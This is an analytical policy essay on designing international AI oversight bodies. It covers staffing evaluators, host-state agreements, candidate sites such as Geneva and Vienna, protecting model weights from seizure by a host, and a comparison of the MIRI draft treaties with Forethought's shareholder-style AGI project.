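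Similarly, most tests of an AI model require only its answers. Staff of any nationality could help write the tests and check the results while the weights stayed on the developer's computers. If a test needed access to the weights, two evaluators from different countries, neither from a rival of the host state, could run it together at the developer's site and take away only the agreed measurements. Technical controls should stop evaluators from copying anything else, but can't stop them from remembering a training method, so they should see training records only when a particular question requires it.

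### Staffing an evaluation team of 60

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from a survey. Suppose that 2,000 people in the world can do the work, and that the agency wants 60 of them. It applies three rules:

- *Conflict rule:* no shares in a developer and no employment by one in the past two years.
- *Pay ceiling:* $200,000 a year.
- *Quota:* no more than eight people of any nationality, slightly above what the UN formula would give the two largest payers.

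| Nationality | Can do the work | Also pass the conflict rule | Would also accept the pay | Most the quota allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 900 | 180 | 18 | 8 |
| Chinese | 500 | 150 | 30 | 8 |
| British | 150 | 60 | 18 | 8 |
| Indian | 150 | 60 | 24 | 8 |
| 30 other nationalities, ten people each | 300 | 150 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 2,000 | 600 | 150 | 92 |

Without any rules, the agency could hire the best 3 percent of the pool. With the conflict rule, it would have to hire 10 percent of those who remain. Adding the pay ceiling raises that share to 40 percent, and adding the quota raises it to about 65 percent, so the agency would be choosing people largely because they were available.

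Many eligible people will not apply, because they don't want to move or have never heard of the agency. If a third of the 150 apply, there are 50 candidates, ten of them Chinese. The quota excludes two of the Chinese candidates, so the agency can fill 48 posts and is 12 short.

Abolishing the quota would add only two people. Suppose the agency lets recent employees of developers join if they sell their shares and do no work on their former employer's models, and that this doubles the number who pass the conflict rule in every group. There would then be 100 applicants, of whom the agency could hire up to 72 within the quota. Raising pay enough to double the number who accept it would have the same effect. In practice, the looser conflict rule would help less unless pay rose too, because people who have just left a developer are used to higher salaries.

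The looser rule also causes little disruption to daily work. If half of the 60 had come from four developers in equal numbers, about eight would have to stand aside whenever the team examined one of those companies. If nationals of the company's home state also stood aside, at most eight more would be unavailable, leaving at least 44 people to do the evaluation.

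## Where the body sits and what the host can do

An evaluation team with members from more than thirty countries can meet only in a country that admits all of them. That country's government also runs the police, the airport and the power supply, and its courts could order the organization to hand over its files unless a treaty prevents this. Founders therefore need a host agreement, a treaty between the organization and the state where it is based.

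### What a host agreement contains

The 1947 agreement between the United Nations and the United States covers most of the usual points. American officials may enter the UN's headquarters in New York only with the Secretary-General's consent, and the UN must not shelter people avoiding arrest. Under a separate 1946 convention, national courts can't hear a case against the UN unless it waives its immunity. Ordinary staff are immune only for their official acts, while the most senior officials have full diplomatic immunity. The UN pays no direct taxes. The United States, unlike most members, taxes its citizens' UN salaries, so the UN reimburses its American staff.

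Diplomats wrote these clauses with people and paper in mind. An AI body would keep test results, and perhaps model weights, on computers, some of them rented, and a clause protecting its premises may not protect a server in someone else's building. Estonia dealt with a similar problem in 2017, when Luxembourg agreed to treat Estonian government data in a Luxembourg data centre as inviolable, much like an embassy. An AI body's host agreement should give its data the same protection and guarantee the right to import chips and use strong encryption.

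The host still has a lot of power. It polices the streets around the building, supplies the electricity and can expel an official who abuses his privileges. It is also well placed to spy. In 2013 *Der Spiegel* reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had broken the encryption of the UN's videoconferencing system in New York.

An organization has the most bargaining power before it chooses a city, because moving later is expensive. Founders should therefore ask every candidate to accept a complete draft host agreement before choosing among them.

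### The duty to admit delegates

The 1947 agreement forbids the United States to obstruct the travel of delegates, staff and people the UN invites, whatever its relations with their governments. The United States must also grant any visas they need free of charge and "as promptly as possible". But Congress attached a national security reservation when it approved the agreement, and American officials have cited the reservation to refuse visas. The UN has not accepted that it overrides the duty to admit these people.

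Two disputes in 1988 tested the agreement. The first was over a new American law that required the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) to close its observer mission to the UN. In April the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that the agreement required the United States to submit the dispute to arbitration. The arbitration never took place, because in June a federal judge in New York ruled that the law did not apply to the mission, and the government did not appeal.

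In November 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the PLO's chairman, who wanted to address the General Assembly. It cited his organization's links to terrorism. The Assembly voted 154 to 2 to move its debate on Palestine to Geneva, where Arafat spoke in December.

In August 2025, before the Assembly's annual meeting, the State Department denied or revoked the visas of Palestinian officials, including President Mahmoud Abbas, but exempted the Palestinian mission in New York. The Assembly voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video. On both occasions the Palestinian leader gave his speech without entering New York.

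An AI council would have more trouble working around a refused visa. It couldn't move to another continent with only 72 hours to decide whether to extend a pause, and its members couldn't safely discuss a dangerous capability over an ordinary video link. Its host agreement should require long-term visas for each state's resident delegation and for all inspectors, so that the host has fewer chances to refuse someone at a critical moment. The treaty should also name a second city with a secure meeting room and let the council move there by a simple majority vote.

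### How states choose a site

#### Negotiation

By the end of 2003, the partners in the ITER fusion project had narrowed their choice of site to Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in Japan. China and Russia backed Cadarache, while the United States and South Korea backed Rokkasho. The deadlock lasted until June 2005, when Japan accepted Cadarache in return for a long list of concessions.

Japan pays about 9 percent of the construction cost but got 20 percent of the staff posts, the right to nominate the first director-general and a share of the industrial contracts that would have gone to Europe. Europe also agreed to pay half the cost of new fusion research facilities in Japan, including a centre at Rokkasho. Spain, which had withdrawn its site in favour of Cadarache, got the agency in Barcelona that manages Europe's contribution.

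The main advantage of negotiation was that it kept all six partners in the project. But it took 18 months and gave away the top job before anyone had looked at candidates. An AI inspectorate could reasonably give the losing city a training centre or a second laboratory, but it should not trade away the post of director-general.

#### Votes and lots

After Britain voted to leave the European Union, two EU agencies had to leave London. Nineteen cities applied to host the European Medicines Agency, which had about 900 staff, and eight applied to host the much smaller European Banking Authority. Ministers from the 27 remaining states chose both new host cities on one day in November 2017, by secret ballot in up to three rounds.

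Milan led the first two rounds of voting to host the medicines agency but tied with Amsterdam in the third, 13 votes to 13, with one state abstaining. The rules called for drawing lots, and Amsterdam won. Paris beat Dublin for the banking authority in the same way.

The procedure was fast and gave no state the chance to hold out for concessions. But ministers did not have to follow the European Commission's assessment of the bids, and staff were far more willing to move to some cities than to others. In a survey before the vote, about 80 percent of the medicines agency's staff were willing to move to Amsterdam, while for eight other cities the figure was under 30 percent. Drawing lots could have left the agency without most of its staff. The agency also remained bound by a London lease that ran until 2039, after an English court ruled that Brexit did not release it.

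Italy and Milan challenged the result. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the ministers' choice was not legally binding and that the decision belonged to the EU's legislators. Parliament and the member states therefore chose the site of the new anti-money-laundering authority together. They held public hearings with the candidate cities and voted jointly in 2024, selecting Frankfurt in the first round.

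Voting is a suitable way to choose the city for an AI body's office if founders first eliminate cities that fail minimum requirements on visas, security and staffing. If every remaining city is good enough, drawing lots to break a tie does little harm.

#### Periodic bids

The Global Water Operators' Partnerships Alliance, which helps water utilities learn from each other, has moved twice after inviting bids to host it. According to GWOPA/UN-Habitat's *Global Water Operators' Partnerships Alliance Charter* (2022), the alliance began in Nairobi in 2009, then moved to Barcelona for 2013–2019 and Bonn for 2020–2025. The host country may send two observers to its steering committee but has no vote there.

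The alliance can move this easily because it is small and because UN-Habitat, the UN agency for cities, employs its staff and manages its money, so the contracts and accounts stay in place when the office moves. Periodic bidding gives the current host a reason to treat the organization well, but it also gives the staff a reason to please any government that might bid next, which would be a serious fault in an inspectorate. Some staff would also resign at every move, and the organization would have to rebuild its secure rooms.

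A single round of bids avoids most of this. In February 2026 Switzerland and Kenya competed for the secretariat of a new scientific panel on chemicals, waste and pollution. Swissinfo's *Geneva bids to host new global anti-pollution body* reported that Switzerland offered 500,000 francs a year, plus a million to start the panel's work. These sums matter to a small panel but would be trivial beside an inspectorate's $200 million budget.

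### An office or a technical site

A secretariat needs meeting rooms, good flight connections, resident diplomats and a host that most members trust. If relations with the host break down, the staff can move elsewhere with their laptops and the organization survives.

A joint laboratory is much harder to move. The 100,000-chip cluster costed earlier would draw roughly 180 megawatts, or about 1.6 terawatt-hours a year, more than CERN uses in a year of full operation. It would need a strong grid connection, cooling, guards and a steady supply of replacement chips. Very few places can provide all of this and also have a reputation for neutrality, so founders who insist on one site for everything will have to compromise on either the laboratory's needs or neutrality.

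A technical site is also worth seizing. The host could keep $5 billion of chips, but the model weights would matter more. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes and fits on a single drive, so the host could copy the weights and keep them even if it later returned the site. Legal protection will not stop a government, or another group controlling the area, if it is prepared to break the law. In Sanaa, the Houthi authorities have raided UN offices and detained dozens of UN staff despite the UN's immunities.

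A host can also refuse to deliver what the partners paid for. In the 1970s Iran lent France $1 billion towards the Eurodif uranium enrichment plant and acquired a right to 10 percent of its output. Iran stopped its payments after the 1979 revolution but later claimed its share of the uranium. France refused to supply any, and the two governments did not settle the financial dispute until 1991. A partner in a joint AI laboratory would lose most of the value of the laboratory's models if it lost access to them for even one year.

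### Protection against seizure

*Using several sites* is the most familiar protection. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together, and their company, Urenco, has plants in all three countries, so none of them can shut down the whole business. But the arrangement gave more people access to the technology, and A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. For an AI laboratory, spreading chips over three countries would protect the computing power, but storing the weights in all three would make them easier to steal.

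*Dividing the keys* protects stored weights better. The laboratory encrypts them and splits the key among, say, five states, so that any three can rebuild it. Adi Shamir published the method in 1979. It uses a curve y = k + ax + bx², where k is the key and a computer picks a and b at random. Each state receives one point on the curve. Three points determine the curve and therefore k. With two points, every possible value of k still fits some curve, so two states learn nothing about the key. A host that seized the disks would hold at most one point, so it could not decrypt the weights alone.

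ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet addresses, protects the master key of the domain name system in a similar way. Each of its two secure facilities has seven volunteer key-holders from different countries, and at least three must take part before anyone can use the key. Britain and the United States also divided control over the Thor nuclear missiles in England, which from 1958 to 1963 needed one key from a British officer and another from an American.

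Neither precedent solves the hardest part of the problem, which is that a model has to be decrypted to run. Some chips keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, but researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated several of these designs, and a host would have the same access and plenty of time. The keys should therefore protect any model that the laboratory isn't using, and the laboratory should rarely run its most dangerous models.

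*Components held abroad* could make captured machines useless. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable its chip-making machines in Taiwan if China invaded. A laboratory's chips could likewise stop working unless three of five states renewed a digital licence every week. Nobody has run a large computing cluster this way, and a fault in the licensing system could stop legitimate work. Disabling the chips also wouldn't prevent the host from using model weights it had already copied on other chips.

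*Inspectors on the premises* have a long record in nuclear plants. The IAEA planned its safeguards at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant around a continuous inspector presence. Inspectors can raise the alarm but can't resist soldiers. North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras in December 2002 and expelled its inspectors within days. Their warning still has some value if the other states can respond within hours, for example by revoking the chips' licences.

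A *neutral host* has less to gain from a seizure. The 1930 convention that set up the Bank for International Settlements in Basel exempts the bank's property from seizure in peace and war. Kazakhstan has hosted the IAEA's reserve of low-enriched uranium since 2019. The agency owns the uranium, and Russia and China have agreed to let it cross their territory. But low-enriched uranium can be bought on the open market, so few states would take great risks to get it. The weights of a leading model would be much more tempting, and a small neutral state might be unable to keep out a great power's intelligence service.

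The best-tested arrangement is an office in a neutral country, with resident inspectors at sites elsewhere. If the body runs a laboratory, dividing the encryption keys among several parties looks like the most promising way to protect stored model weights. No precedent shows how to protect the weights of a running model from a determined host.

### Vienna against Geneva

States are already competing to host an international AI body before one has been created. In September 2026 Finland and Norway launched an appeal, set out in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). At a follow-up meeting on 28 October, Austria proposed an international AI centre under the UN in Vienna. Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reported that leaders from 31 countries attended and that experts from interested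 states would go on to discuss possible international mechanisms.

The case for Vienna rests on the institutions it already hosts. It has one of the UN's four headquarters, the only one in the EU. The IAEA and the organization preparing to enforce the ban on nuclear tests are also there, so the city has people who know how to run inspections. Krone's *Chancellor Wants to Bring UN AI Center to Vienna* reports that Austria joins the Security Council for two years in January 2027. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has warned about AI's dangers, called the initiative "an important contribution", according to Vindobona's *Austria and AI Governance*.

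The proposal still lacks detail. As Krone noted, the government has not specified the centre's size or who would fund it, and neither the United States nor China had backed the Finnish-Norwegian appeal. Austria plans to finish a concept in 2027 and present it to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. State Secretary Alexander Pröll included the centre in a national AI agenda on 19 November. OTS's *KIPPPUNKT* (2026) shows that the same agenda favours small, scattered data centres running on renewable energy. These would suit a testing office far better than a large laboratory.

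Geneva already has an established diplomatic base. About 185 countries keep permanent missions there, so a new council could start work without asking small states to open another. The city is the seat of the International Telecommunication Union, and in July 2026 it hosted the first Global Dialogue, with more than 3,000 participants. It will also host the next global AI summit on 21–22 June 2027. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* quotes the Swiss minister Albert Rösti calling the city "the natural home for this work".

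Geneva's main weakness is cost. The UN's shortage of money has pushed agencies to move jobs to cheaper cities. Swissinfo's *Rival cities vie to 'poach' international organisations from Geneva* quotes a Swiss official who accuses other European governments of "blatant poaching". Some offer a payment for each post that moves. In June the Swiss government approved 269 million francs to support international organizations in Geneva, partly to support the city's ambitions in AI. Swiss officials argue that rivals exaggerate the savings, because an agency that moves has to replace its conference rooms and diplomatic contacts.

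Swiss politicians also disagree about what Geneva should offer. Rösti wants minimal regulation and thinks companies should carry much of the responsibility, according to Watson's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. Members of all six parliamentary groups want Switzerland to push for minimum standards on extreme risks at the summit. According to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*, the government was willing to accept their motions by November. The National Council, the lower house, had yet to vote on them.

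One of those members, Gerhard Andrey, would separate the office from the technical work. He proposes in inside-it.ch's *Parldigi direkt* that states negotiate in Geneva, Switzerland's cybersecurity institute test models, and the Alps supercomputer in Ticino contribute to a multi-site research network. This plan is more sensible than keeping the office and technical work together, whichever city gets the office.

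Austria and Switzerland are both officially neutral, but Austria joined the EU in 1995 and has to apply its sanctions. Switzerland can choose whether to apply them, but it adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia in 2022, and Russia no longer regards it as neutral. Switzerland's reputation for neutrality also suffered in 2020, when journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened encryption machines to governments around the world. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) will instead sit in Shanghai. Vindobona reports that UN members still disagree on whether they need a new body.

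### Scoring three sites

Suppose the inspectorate wants its office, its secure computers and its evaluators in one place. The candidates are Geneva, Vienna and northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The scores out of 10 are rough judgements. Neutrality is how far both leading AI powers would trust the host, and technical capacity covers electricity, data centres and local specialists.

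| Criterion | Geneva | Vienna | Northern Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Access for diplomats | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Technical capacity | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Low cost | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Average without neutrality | 5 | 6 | 7 |

If neutrality has weight w and the other three criteria share the rest equally, a site's total is w times its neutrality score plus (1 − w) times its average on the other three, shown in the last row. The total is 5 + 3w for Geneva, 6 for Vienna at any weight, and 7 − 6w for northern Virginia.

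| Weight of neutrality | Geneva | Vienna | Northern Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 25% | 5.75 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

Northern Virginia ranks first if neutrality gets less than about 17 percent of the weight, Vienna if it gets between 17 and 33 percent, and Geneva if it gets more. The order in the last row is the reverse of the order in the first. Founders should therefore agree on the weights before they see the bids, because afterwards every government will argue for the weight that favours its own candidate.

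A weighted total also lets cheap electricity make up for the fact that a major member would never accept the host. Setting a minimum score for neutrality would be safer, and a minimum of 5 would eliminate northern Virginia. Putting the computers elsewhere has much the same effect, because the row for technical capacity can then be dropped. Without that row, northern Virginia can't win at any weight, and Geneva overtakes Vienna only when neutrality counts for more than 43 percent.

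The ranking of Geneva and Vienna depends heavily on the two-point gap between their neutrality scores. If Switzerland's sanctions and the Crypto AG affair reduced Geneva's score to 6, Vienna would lead at every neutrality weight below 100 percent. The founders should ask Washington and Beijing how they see the two hosts before scoring either city.

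## A verification agency and a joint laboratory worked through choice by choice

Most proposals for AI bodies describe what the body would do but leave its voting rules, funding and location for later. Three draft treaties, two for a verification agency and one for a joint laboratory, are detailed enough to examine on all six questions.

### Two drafts of a verification treaty

Both verification treaties come from people connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Two months later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed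 a second treaty, which reuses much of the first one's wording but gives power to different states.

The November draft would stop general AI capabilities from advancing until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which may take decades. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties, and requires monitoring of runs above 10^22. Anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep their chips in a declared facility where inspectors can check how they are used. The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient.

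The September draft would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with the same three organs as the OPCW. Each state has one vote in the plenary. The executive council has 15 members, also with one vote each: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the plenary elects for two years. The article on the agency mentions no veto for the permanent five. Ten members are a quorum, so six votes could be enough to keep a tighter training limit in force, even if the United States and China both voted against it.

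The November draft has no plenary, and its council starts with only two members, the United States and China. "All proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members", and each member can veto the technical staff's decisions.

| Choice | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting of all members | Plenary every year, one vote each | Review conference every three years |
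| Council | 15 states | The United States and China at first |
| Approving a challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Both members |
| Appointing or recalling the director-general | Two-thirds of the council | Both members |
| Keeping an urgent threshold change after 30 days | Majority of council members voting | Both members |
| Regular budget | Assessed contributions from all parties, on a scale derived from the UN's | Assessed contributions from council members only |

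Scher and colleagues give two reasons for the small council, and these probably explain the change. They argue that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that the rules are easier to adapt when fewer states have to agree. Abecassis compares the arrangement to a defensive military coalition of former rivals, which would be unlikely to let its smaller members outvote the largest.

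The first reason is convincing, but the second is only partly right. Two governments can meet faster than 15, but either can block a change. Suppose each council member has a 70 percent chance of supporting a change and decides independently. Two members both support it 49 percent of the time, while a majority of 15 does so 95 percent of the time. Governments don't decide independently, so the true gap is smaller, but a two-member council will still reject many changes that a larger one would pass.

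### Who can change a limit

In both drafts, the director-general can change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Under the September draft, the council tries to reach consensus for 24 hours and then decides by majority. Under the November draft, the change lapses if either power does not approve it.

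The November text is less clear about ordinary updates. Under one article, the technical staff *propose* changes to definitions and inspection methods, but under another they may *make* such changes, subject to the council's veto. Founders should choose the second version, because a government could not then block an update by ignoring it. The update would stand until a government openly objected, so a government that wanted to keep an outdated limit would have to defend it.

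Other states have no vote on changes to the treaty itself. They may recommend amendments, but the council "is not obligated to adopt them", and an amendment binds everyone once the United States and China agree.

Scher and colleagues accept that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. They propose to stop the fall by banning the research that causes it. But researchers are harder to monitor than data centres, and a single discovery can have a large effect. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. The technical staff would test models trained below the limit to check whether it was still low enough. If it wasn't, any reduction lasting more than 30 days would still need both powers' agreement. A schedule of automatic reductions would be a useful addition to the draft.

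### When Washington and Beijing disagree

Suppose American satellites spot what looks like an undeclared data centre in western China. Under the November draft, a challenge inspection "requires approval by consensus of the Executive Council", and nothing requires the suspected state to stand aside. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. Under the September draft, China would have one vote out of 15.

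The proposal partly makes up for this by letting both powers run their own verification. The agency must give them everything it learns, and inspectors are always present at declared sites, so neither power needs the other's approval to detect cheating there. But challenge inspections are mainly for hidden sites, where no inspectors are permanently present.

If the two still disagree, the treaty lets any party with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. These are meant to be a last resort, and the other parties promise not to retaliate against measured ones. The council reviews each action afterwards, but it can find an American or Chinese strike unjustified only if the state that carried it out agrees. A blocked inspection could therefore leave two nuclear powers choosing between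 trusting each other and using force.

The New START treaty had a better rule, which let the United States and Russia each carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory without asking a joint council. The November draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country. It could let each of the two powers order up to that many on the other's territory by right. Both would worry about spying, but the cap would limit how much either could learn.

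Consensus also makes the staff's discretion more important, because a new policy needs both governments' approval while a staff decision stands until one of them objects. The staff would classify research as permitted, controlled or prohibited and approve every transfer of AI chips. They could also have chips switched off if they couldn't verify what the chips were doing. Washington and Beijing couldn't review all of these decisions, and many would therefore stand because neither government had looked at them.

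The director-general serves four years, renewable once. Both powers must agree to a recall, so either one can protect the director-general from being removed as José Bustani was. Both must also agree to reappointment, which gives a director-general good reason to avoid offending either of them towards the end of the first term. The article that creates the staff has no rules on recruitment, nationality or conflicts of interest, though the treaty requires both the inspected state and the state requesting a challenge inspection to approve the inspectors. The treaty names no city for the headquarters.

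The financing clause is risky. If the United States and China split the budget equally and one stops paying, a two-month reserve would cover the shortfall for four months. Either can also refuse to adopt a budget, and the article has no fallback. Adding two council members and dividing the bill equally among the four would stretch the reserve to eight months if one stopped paying, but would also add two vetoes. To add payers without adding vetoes, the founders would have to separate contributions from council seats, as the September draft does.

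### Why the leader and everyone else would join

The strongest objection to both drafts is that the leading country has the most to lose. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They reply that the lead is worth little if whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They also estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so the United States has reason to insist on a joint halt.

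This works only on governments that accept something like the authors' estimate of the risk. In 2025 they thought neither government was worried enough, so they suggest starting with measures such as joint declarations and greater transparency, and adding restrictions as political support grows. That is sensible, but with every year of delay there are more chips to find and more capable models already in circulation.

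Most other states would object that the November draft excludes them from decisions. They could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable all their large chip clusters. The paper predicts that they would join anyway, because members may keep and buy AI chips under supervision while outsiders may not, and because the two powers could impose sanctions. It also says the council can expand. These reasons explain why a small state might comply, but not why it would consider the arrangement fair. The Netherlands would have enough leverage to demand a seat because its company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

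A third objection is that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and control chips. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. This reply is mainly for readers who think developers could control such a system, which Scher and colleagues themselves doubt. They also suggest narrow legal powers and more transparency, which would be worth having whichever side is right.

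### The Baruch Plan and the veto

Governments had a similar argument about vetoes in 1946. That June, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity and would license and inspect the rest.

Baruch based his plan on a report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, whose advisers thought that inspectors could never reliably police rival national programmes. If the authority alone could run dangerous plants, any other such plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The report also proposed spreading the authority's plants over several countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the seizure would alert other governments, which would still have plants on theirs.

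Baruch added a requirement that violators be certain of punishment, and he insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, refused to give up the veto. He wanted states to ban and destroy atomic weapons first, while the United States meant to keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union also expected to lose most votes, because American allies and partners held most of the seats.

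In December the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, conceded that the veto would not apply to the daily work of inspectors, though it would still cover punishment. The commission approved the American plan at the end of the month by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because the Security Council could not adopt it over a Soviet veto.

The quarrel over the veto was probably not the main reason the plan failed, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Soviet scientists tested one four years later. But Acheson thought Baruch's demand had made Soviet agreement even less likely and gained nothing, because no clause can force a great power to accept punishment.

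The November draft avoids two of the 1946 disputes. Both powers keep a veto, and both must declare and consolidate their chips within the same 120 days, so neither has to disarm first. But the draft also lets them veto challenge inspections, which is more than Molotov asked for. A better compromise would keep the veto for punishment and new limits, where it is hard to avoid, and remove it from fact-finding.

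### Certifying countries instead of companies

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would avoid much of the fight over inspectors by assessing governments' rules instead of individual firms or models. It would certify a country if its regulators applied agreed standards to civilian AI. Certified countries would ban imports whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialized chips. The organization could make these trade barriers a condition of certification, so that countries outside it would lose more trade as more countries joined.

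This makes several of the six choices easier. Auditors who read laws and visit regulators don't need access to model weights, so states have less reason to refuse them, and the organization could be fairly small and be based almost anywhere. The hardest choice would be who votes on a certificate, because denying one would cut a country off from its customers.

This kind of pressure has worked in aviation. In January 2014 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that India's regulator did not meet international safety standards. Indian airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any. India hired dozens of inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015. But Indian airlines badly wanted access to the American market. Such pressure would be much harder to use against the United States, because countries that banned products made with American AI would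 also hurt their own economies.

A certificate also shows only that a government *can* regulate its companies. A government with an excellent regulator could still run its own secret laboratory. Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI and base it on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering, none of which polices weapons programmes. Certification therefore looks promising for safety standards but can't enforce a limit that governments want to break.

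### A laboratory with shareholders

Forethought wants an international project with a monopoly on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), whereas Baruch wanted an authority that owned the dangerous plants. By AGI it means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The proposal is a work-in-progress note with a draft treaty attached, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

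The project would have nine founding members. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are essential to making advanced chips. The proposal leaves out Taiwan to make Chinese membership more likely. China would be invited to join later, because the United States would probably not accept it as a founder. Members would need the project's permission to train a model above 10^27 FLOP, a threshold a thousand times higher than the limit in MIRI's November draft.

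| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders, together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Other investors, including companies | 23% | Countries only |

Votes follow equity, and founders invest in proportion to their equity, so the equity split in this table largely determines membership, voting and financing. A country that can't pay therefore has little influence. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project cost that much, the eight smaller founders would owe $150 billion, or nearly $19 billion each if split equally. That is about 7 percent of New Zealand's annual national income. The actual bills would be higher, because the tenth of the equity reserved for countries in good standing brings in no money.

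Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, and every other member's voting-power index would be zero. "Major decisions" need two-thirds, and include which company develops the AI, what values it must follow, when to deploy a model and whether to amend the treaty. Starting or pausing a training run isn't on the list, although two-thirds must approve the safety policy that governs development.

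Even the two-thirds rule may not restrain the United States. The draft doesn't specify whether the total includes unsold equity or companies' nonvoting equity. If it includes both, the United States needs about 15 more percentage points, and the founders together have just enough, with 67 percent. If only equity with votes counts, the United States starts with 52 of the founders' 67 points, or 78 percent, and can make major decisions alone until countries that aren't founders hold more than 11 points.

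Forethought's summary of the plan closes this gap by also requiring two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree. The draft treaty leaves out that condition. Founders should restore it, because without it the other members might have no power over the decisions that matter most to them.

Countries outside the project are in good standing if they don't attack members or train frontier models without permission. Those in good standing can buy access to some of the project's models, trade in products made with AI and split 10 percent of the profits, half divided equally among countries and half by population. If the project made a profit of $100 billion a year, a country of one million people would receive about $27 million and India about $900 million, assuming nearly every country qualified. Countries in bad standing lose all trade related to AI.

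Half of the computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The summary proposes two ways to protect the smaller founders from an American seizure. Every founder would have access to switches that disable the data centres, and the model weights would be encrypted so that only six founders together could unlock them. The draft treaty includes neither protection. Forethought admits that the United States might reject the switches, and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

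The draft also doesn't provide for a headquarters, a director-general or rules for hiring staff. The project would contract the work out to one or more AI companies, so the people who built AGI would work for a private employer. A treaty would at least need to settle who can dismiss them, what shares they may hold and whom they must obey if the company and the governors disagree.

### The case against the shareholders' plan

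One reader called the plan a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes, mistakenly attributing to them the 67 percent that all nine founders hold together. The complaint about concentrated power is still fair. Forethought agrees that the arrangement is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people. But it argues that the realistic alternative is AGI under American control alone, and that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single country. That is plausible if the other members can block some actions, which again depends on the second condition for major decisions.

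The opposite objection is that the United States has no reason to accept even these limits. Forethought lists benefits, such as shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips, and threats other countries could make, such as withholding the machines that make advanced chips or building a rival project. It thinks these threats would become more credible if governments believed AGI was close. But the United States would then have more reason to go alone, because the prize would look larger and negotiations would take time. A coalition that formed before approaching Washington, as Forethought recommends, would have a better chance of persuading it than nine governments bargaining separately.

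The author has since become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to make AI systems do what people want. If so, the case for giving one project a monopoly is weaker.

### Intelsat's terms and how they changed

Forethought's preferred model is Intelsat, the satellite consortium. The United States could have built a system alone in the 1960s but wanted the prestige of an international one, so it gave up some control.

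The interim agreements of 1964 gave 61 percent of the shares and votes to Comsat, an American company that also managed the system. Western European countries had 30.5 percent, and Canada, Japan and Australia had the remaining 8.5 percent. Newcomers could receive at most 17 percent in total, with the original members' shares shrinking in proportion. The American share therefore could not fall below 50.6 percent, which is 83 percent of 61. Important decisions also needed some votes from other members.

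These terms were temporary from the start. Negotiations on permanent ones began in 1969, and the definitive agreements came into force in February 1973. From then on, each member invested roughly in proportion to its use of the system and had board votes roughly in proportion to its investment. No member could have more than 40 percent of the votes, however much it used the satellites.

A substantive decision needed the support of at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or of all but three governors, however many votes they held. Because of the second rule, even a member with 40 percent of the votes needed at least three allies to block a decision. Each state also had one vote in an assembly, but the board had most of the power.

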